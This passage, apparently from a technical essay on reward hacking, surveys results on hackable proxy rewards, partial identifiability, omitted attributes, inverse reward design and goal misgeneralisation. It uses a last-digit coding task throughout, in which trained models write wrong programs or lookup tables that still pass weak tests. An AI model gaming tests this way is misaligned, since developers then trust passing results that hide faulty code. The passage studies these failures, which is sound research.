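The result weakens when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a detail in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. A set of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on one line, shows why this condition is needed. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, any non-constant proxy either ranks them the same way, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable.

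Even with finitely many policies, only some omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because it then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. The omitted rooms together must not be worth more than any single room the proxy includes.

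Some infinite sets of policies also contain no inversions, including one that matters for training. With a KL penalty and no other terms in the reward, the optimum does not change the ratio of right to wrong programs among those that pass. Correctness and the pass rate therefore rise together as the penalty weakens, so no two policies along that path form an inversion. The path that follows the plain gradient, with no penalty, does contain one. In the earlier calculation, the pass rate rose from 70% to 99% along that path while the share of right programs fell from 12.5% to 4%. The theorem proves that the set contains an inversion, but the training algorithm determines whether the model passes through it.

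Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, calling a hackable pair "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts even tiny inversions, and policies that no training run would reach. One way to relax it is to require both gaps to exceed some ε, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does for errors in a model of the environment. This excludes trivial cases but not the one in the table, where both gaps are 0.5. If the suite accepts every right program, then for any inversion on a single task with rewards of 0 and 1, at least one of the two gaps must be 0.5 or less. This limit no longer holds if a test is so strict that it rejects right programs. In the factorial example, the right program earns 0 and the lookup table earns 1, so both gaps are 1.

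*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes another relaxation, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of a reference policy, and it defines hacking as the policy with the highest proxy reward doing worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the starting model, which is right 10% of the time, then always writing A counts as hacking and always writing B doesn't, even though both earn the highest possible proxy reward. When policies tie for the highest proxy reward like this, applying the definition requires specifying how training breaks the tie.

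### What the data leave open

These results compare a proxy with a true reward that somebody already knows. Developers also try to learn the true reward from data, such as expert demonstrations or people's choices between two examples of behaviour. Ties limit this approach too, because different rewards can fit the same data equally well.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which rewards the common kinds of data can't distinguish. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward R to data f(R). Two rewards belong to the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and even unlimited data of that kind can't separate them, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*.

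Whether that matters depends on what the developer will compute from the learned reward. Call this g(R). The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, so a developer who only needs the best policy can use either the original rewards or the doubled ones.

Tests fit the same description. Let each candidate intention be a function from integers to outputs, and let f give that function's answers on 123, 25 and 30. "Return the last digit" and "return Python's remainder after dividing by 10" produce the same data. This ambiguity is harmless if g is the behaviour on positive numbers, but not if g includes −123. A developer can't judge whether a test suite leaves too much ambiguity without knowing which inputs people will give the program.

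Some of the differences between rewards that training data can't identify concern events that never occur in training, while others concern events that do. Data about complete sequences of behaviour, for instance, don't constrain the reward for unreachable events. For an example with events that do occur, suppose an action leads equally often to two outcomes, and we can learn only its average reward of 1 from the data. The two outcomes might be worth 1 each, or 0 and 2. If the action later leads to the second outcome 90% of the time, its average reward is 1 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of data sources, if an action has different effects in training and in use, rewards that fit the training data perfectly can give it any average value in use. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

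They also prove that using two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, if each reveals something the other doesn't. The tests and relations from the previous section are an example. For one-byte inputs, the three tests alone leave 10²⁵³ possible functions, the relations for changing the sign and adding 10 leave 10¹⁰, and the tests and relations together leave 10⁷.

### Features that the reward leaves out

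In the cases so far, a behaviour that the reward omits is free to vary. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimisation makes it worse. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. They all share a limited resource, so the robot can't keep raising all of them indefinitely.

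Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes, advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and community well-being.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
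|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. Someone who checked the system only early on would have good evidence that the proxy was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could score higher by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. The minimum may still be tolerable.

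By the stronger theorem, optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually pushes utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the first condition means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. It holds, for instance, when each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it takes, given some technical conditions on utility and the constraint.

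The most important assumption is that every attribute uses up the shared resource. Without it, optimising the reward creates no pressure to reduce an omitted attribute. In the last-digit task, handling negative numbers takes a call to `abs`. If the reward counts only passing tests, including that call doesn't lower the reward, so training has no pressure to remove it. A length penalty does lower the reward for the extra code, so training shifts towards A, as in the earlier example. A time limit or a cap on an agent's steps can have the same effect, because work on untested behaviour leaves less time for work on the tests.

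*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box, with a vase standing in its path. The paper notes that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Here, the robot earns the same reward whether it breaks the vase or spares it. But going around the vase takes longer, so this seemingly harmless tie becomes a small preference for damage if the reward includes even a slight time penalty.

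Behaviour that the tests omit can also improve. A program that computes the last digit by a general method gets thousands of untested numbers right with no extra code, and adding varied tests makes such a method more attractive relative to a table of answers. The theorem excludes this because it assumes that improving any attribute always uses resources. It therefore fits content recommendation, where attention is scarce, better than it fits a short function. A large software project is somewhere between the two, since good shared structure helps many features at once, but building it takes effort that separate tests of each feature may not reward.

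Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its current level. If the proxy matches the person's utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Tests of existing features work a little like this when an agent changes a program, but they protect only the features they cover, and it is hard to protect attributes nobody has listed. The second remedy is to let the person keep changing the proxy. If the robot may destroy resources wastefully, the best guarantee is to switch it off at once. If the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only to raise those in the proxy, then a proxy made of what the person currently cares about most guarantees improvement for a while. The person must replace that proxy before their priorities shift, so the robot mustn't change the world faster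 than the person can respond.

### Two ways to interpret an untested input

The suite for the last-digit task has no test for −123. One interpretation is that the reward is the whole objective. Every output for −123 is then equally good, and program A has no fault because it earns the full reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward this way, since only the score enters the update.

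The other interpretation treats the reward as evidence about an objective that the designer never fully wrote down. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) turned this into a method in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the environment the designer had in mind. A robot that knows the proxy and that environment can then infer how probable each possible true reward is.

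In their main example, a designer trains a robot on a map of dirt and grass and rewards it for reaching a target while preferring dirt. The robot later meets lava. Because the training map had no lava, the designer would have written the same proxy reward whether or not the true reward heavily penalised lava. The robot can't rule out the penalty, so it plans for the worst case among the rewards it considers likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this robot usually avoided the lava, while one that took the proxy literally often drove across it.

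The same reasoning applies to −123. Suppose whoever wrote the tests might have intended the last digit as written (3), Python's remainder (7) or a remainder with a minus sign (−3), with prior probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. All three intentions would lead to the same tests, so seeing the tests leaves these probabilities unchanged. For 47, all three intentions give 7, so it doesn't matter which one was meant.

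What a program should do with −123 then depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *k*, and stopping with an error be worth 0. Returning 3 is worth

0.9 − 0.1*k*

on average, so it beats stopping whenever *k* is below 9. If the three intentions had been equally likely, *k* would have to be below 0.5. The three tests are the same in both cases, and the prior makes all the difference.

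Worst-case planning is more cautious. Every answer is wrong under at least one of the three intentions, so a program that planned for the worst case would stop, even if one answer had a 90% chance of being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own robot, which avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

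The prior also has to include the true intention. If "return the last digit as written" is not among the possible intentions, inference cannot find it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the general requirement as a prior over true rewards and a feasible way to update it. In the last-digit task, most of this prior comes from the description, which includes the words "last digit" and "integer". Treating tests as evidence therefore means using the description again, after the process had reduced it to three numbers.

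Contract law has long dealt with gaps of this kind. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that people routinely leave contracts incomplete because complete ones are too costly or impossible to write. The parties may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or rely on a third party such as a court to fill the gap. For a test suite, the equivalents are asking the person who set the task and having a reviewer decide. People don't generally treat the omission of an event from a contract as proof that the parties had no preference about it.

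Training with a KL penalty partly resembles this second interpretation. The optimal policy reweights the starting model's probabilities by reward, much as Bayes' rule reweights a prior by evidence, so programs with equal reward keep their relative probabilities, as the three intentions above do. But the prior here covers the programs the model tends to write, which may differ from what the person wants, and the training doesn't reward the model for asking when its likely programs behave differently.

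### When the reward is right and the habit is wrong

A model can also pursue an unintended goal when every reward it received in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which such a model remains capable in a new situation but uses its abilities for something other than the intended goal.

In the game CoinRun, an agent earns reward if and only if it collects a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this game to show that a correct reward isn't enough. During training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end.

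Shah and colleagues give another example, this one without reinforcement learning. They gave a language model ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6, in which the model should ask for the unknown values and then answer. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked for 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?". The samples were correct, but they were consistent with both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question before answering".

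Program A looks like another such case. The expected answers for 123, 25 and 30 are all correct, A gives all of them, and it goes wrong only on a kind of input that the tests don't include. Yet the reward also looks faulty, since the suite gave full reward to a wrong program. Both descriptions fit because the feedback was right about the three inputs but wrong about the whole program, which is what the model in training produces.

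Asking what a perfect checker would have done separates the two failures for the model being trained.

| | What a perfect checker would change | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks include negative numbers, but the tests use only positive ones | A would earn 0 instead of 1 | Tests with negative inputs |
| Every training task excludes negative numbers, and the model later writes A for a task that includes them | Nothing, because every reward was right | Training tasks with negative inputs |

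Better tests on the same tasks would not help the model in the second row, which needs more varied tasks. Shah and colleagues found that greater variety in training helped in two of their cases. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, because monsters had nearly always been present in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes learned to stop. More varied levels also prevented the failure in CoinRun. They note that it is hard to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter.

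*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the two failures can occur together. A model might learn to ignore the signs of numbers because some tasks have weak tests and others lack negative numbers. If a model can't write a program that handles negative numbers even when someone asks for one, that is a capability failure, which neither row describes.

Both failures depend on what machine-learning researchers call underspecification, which occurs when several functions fit everything seen in training but differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a problem across machine learning, not just for rewards or programs. If ordinary held-out tests come from the same source as the old tests, they have the same gaps and can wrongly reassure a developer.

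### Do good priors make ties harmless?

The strongest argument against worrying about tied rewards is that models don't choose at random among the programs that could pass the tests, and would only ever write a tiny fraction of them. Skalse and colleagues concede that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care. Shah and colleagues warn that correct feedback can lead to wrong goals, but they also expect a model's built-in tendencies to make one of the possible goals much more likely than the others. When Zhang trained small models on weak tests, the measured harm was indistinguishable from zero.

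This objection is right about the size of the tied class, but that size is almost no guide to risk. Risk depends on *c*/(*c* + *f*), the share of passing programs that are correct, and a model's habits can make that share high even when the test suite is poor. If a model writes a correct program 90% of the time and a particular shortcut once in a million attempts, the shortcut hardly matters.

But the share of passing programs that are shortcuts also depends on how often the model writes the right program, so the same habits can produce mostly shortcuts on a hard task. Suppose the right program turns up once in a billion attempts and the shortcut still turns up once in a million. Then 99.9% of the passing programs are shortcuts, even though the shortcut is no more common than before, and a search that continues until something passes will almost certainly end with one. A good prior therefore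 protects least on the tasks the model finds hardest, where GRPO also reinforces a rare pass most strongly.

The number of answers scored in training also matters. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run scored about 5.3 million. A shortcut that occurs once in a million attempts would probably never have come up in that run if it were limited to one task, but would have come up about five times if it worked on every task. Each time, training would have made it more likely on all of them. So the prior needs to make shared shortcuts much rarer than isolated mistakes.

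A prior can be natural without being good. A model that favours short, common code will lean towards `n % 10`. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often tendencies like this lead to the wrong goal, because they designed many of their examples to show the failure. They call for systematic work on how likely it is.

A developer can test the objection for a particular model and set of tasks by measuring leakiness before training, as Zhang did. If leakiness is low, the objection is right about the prior. If no sampled program passes, the developer can't tell from the sample which kind of program will pass first.
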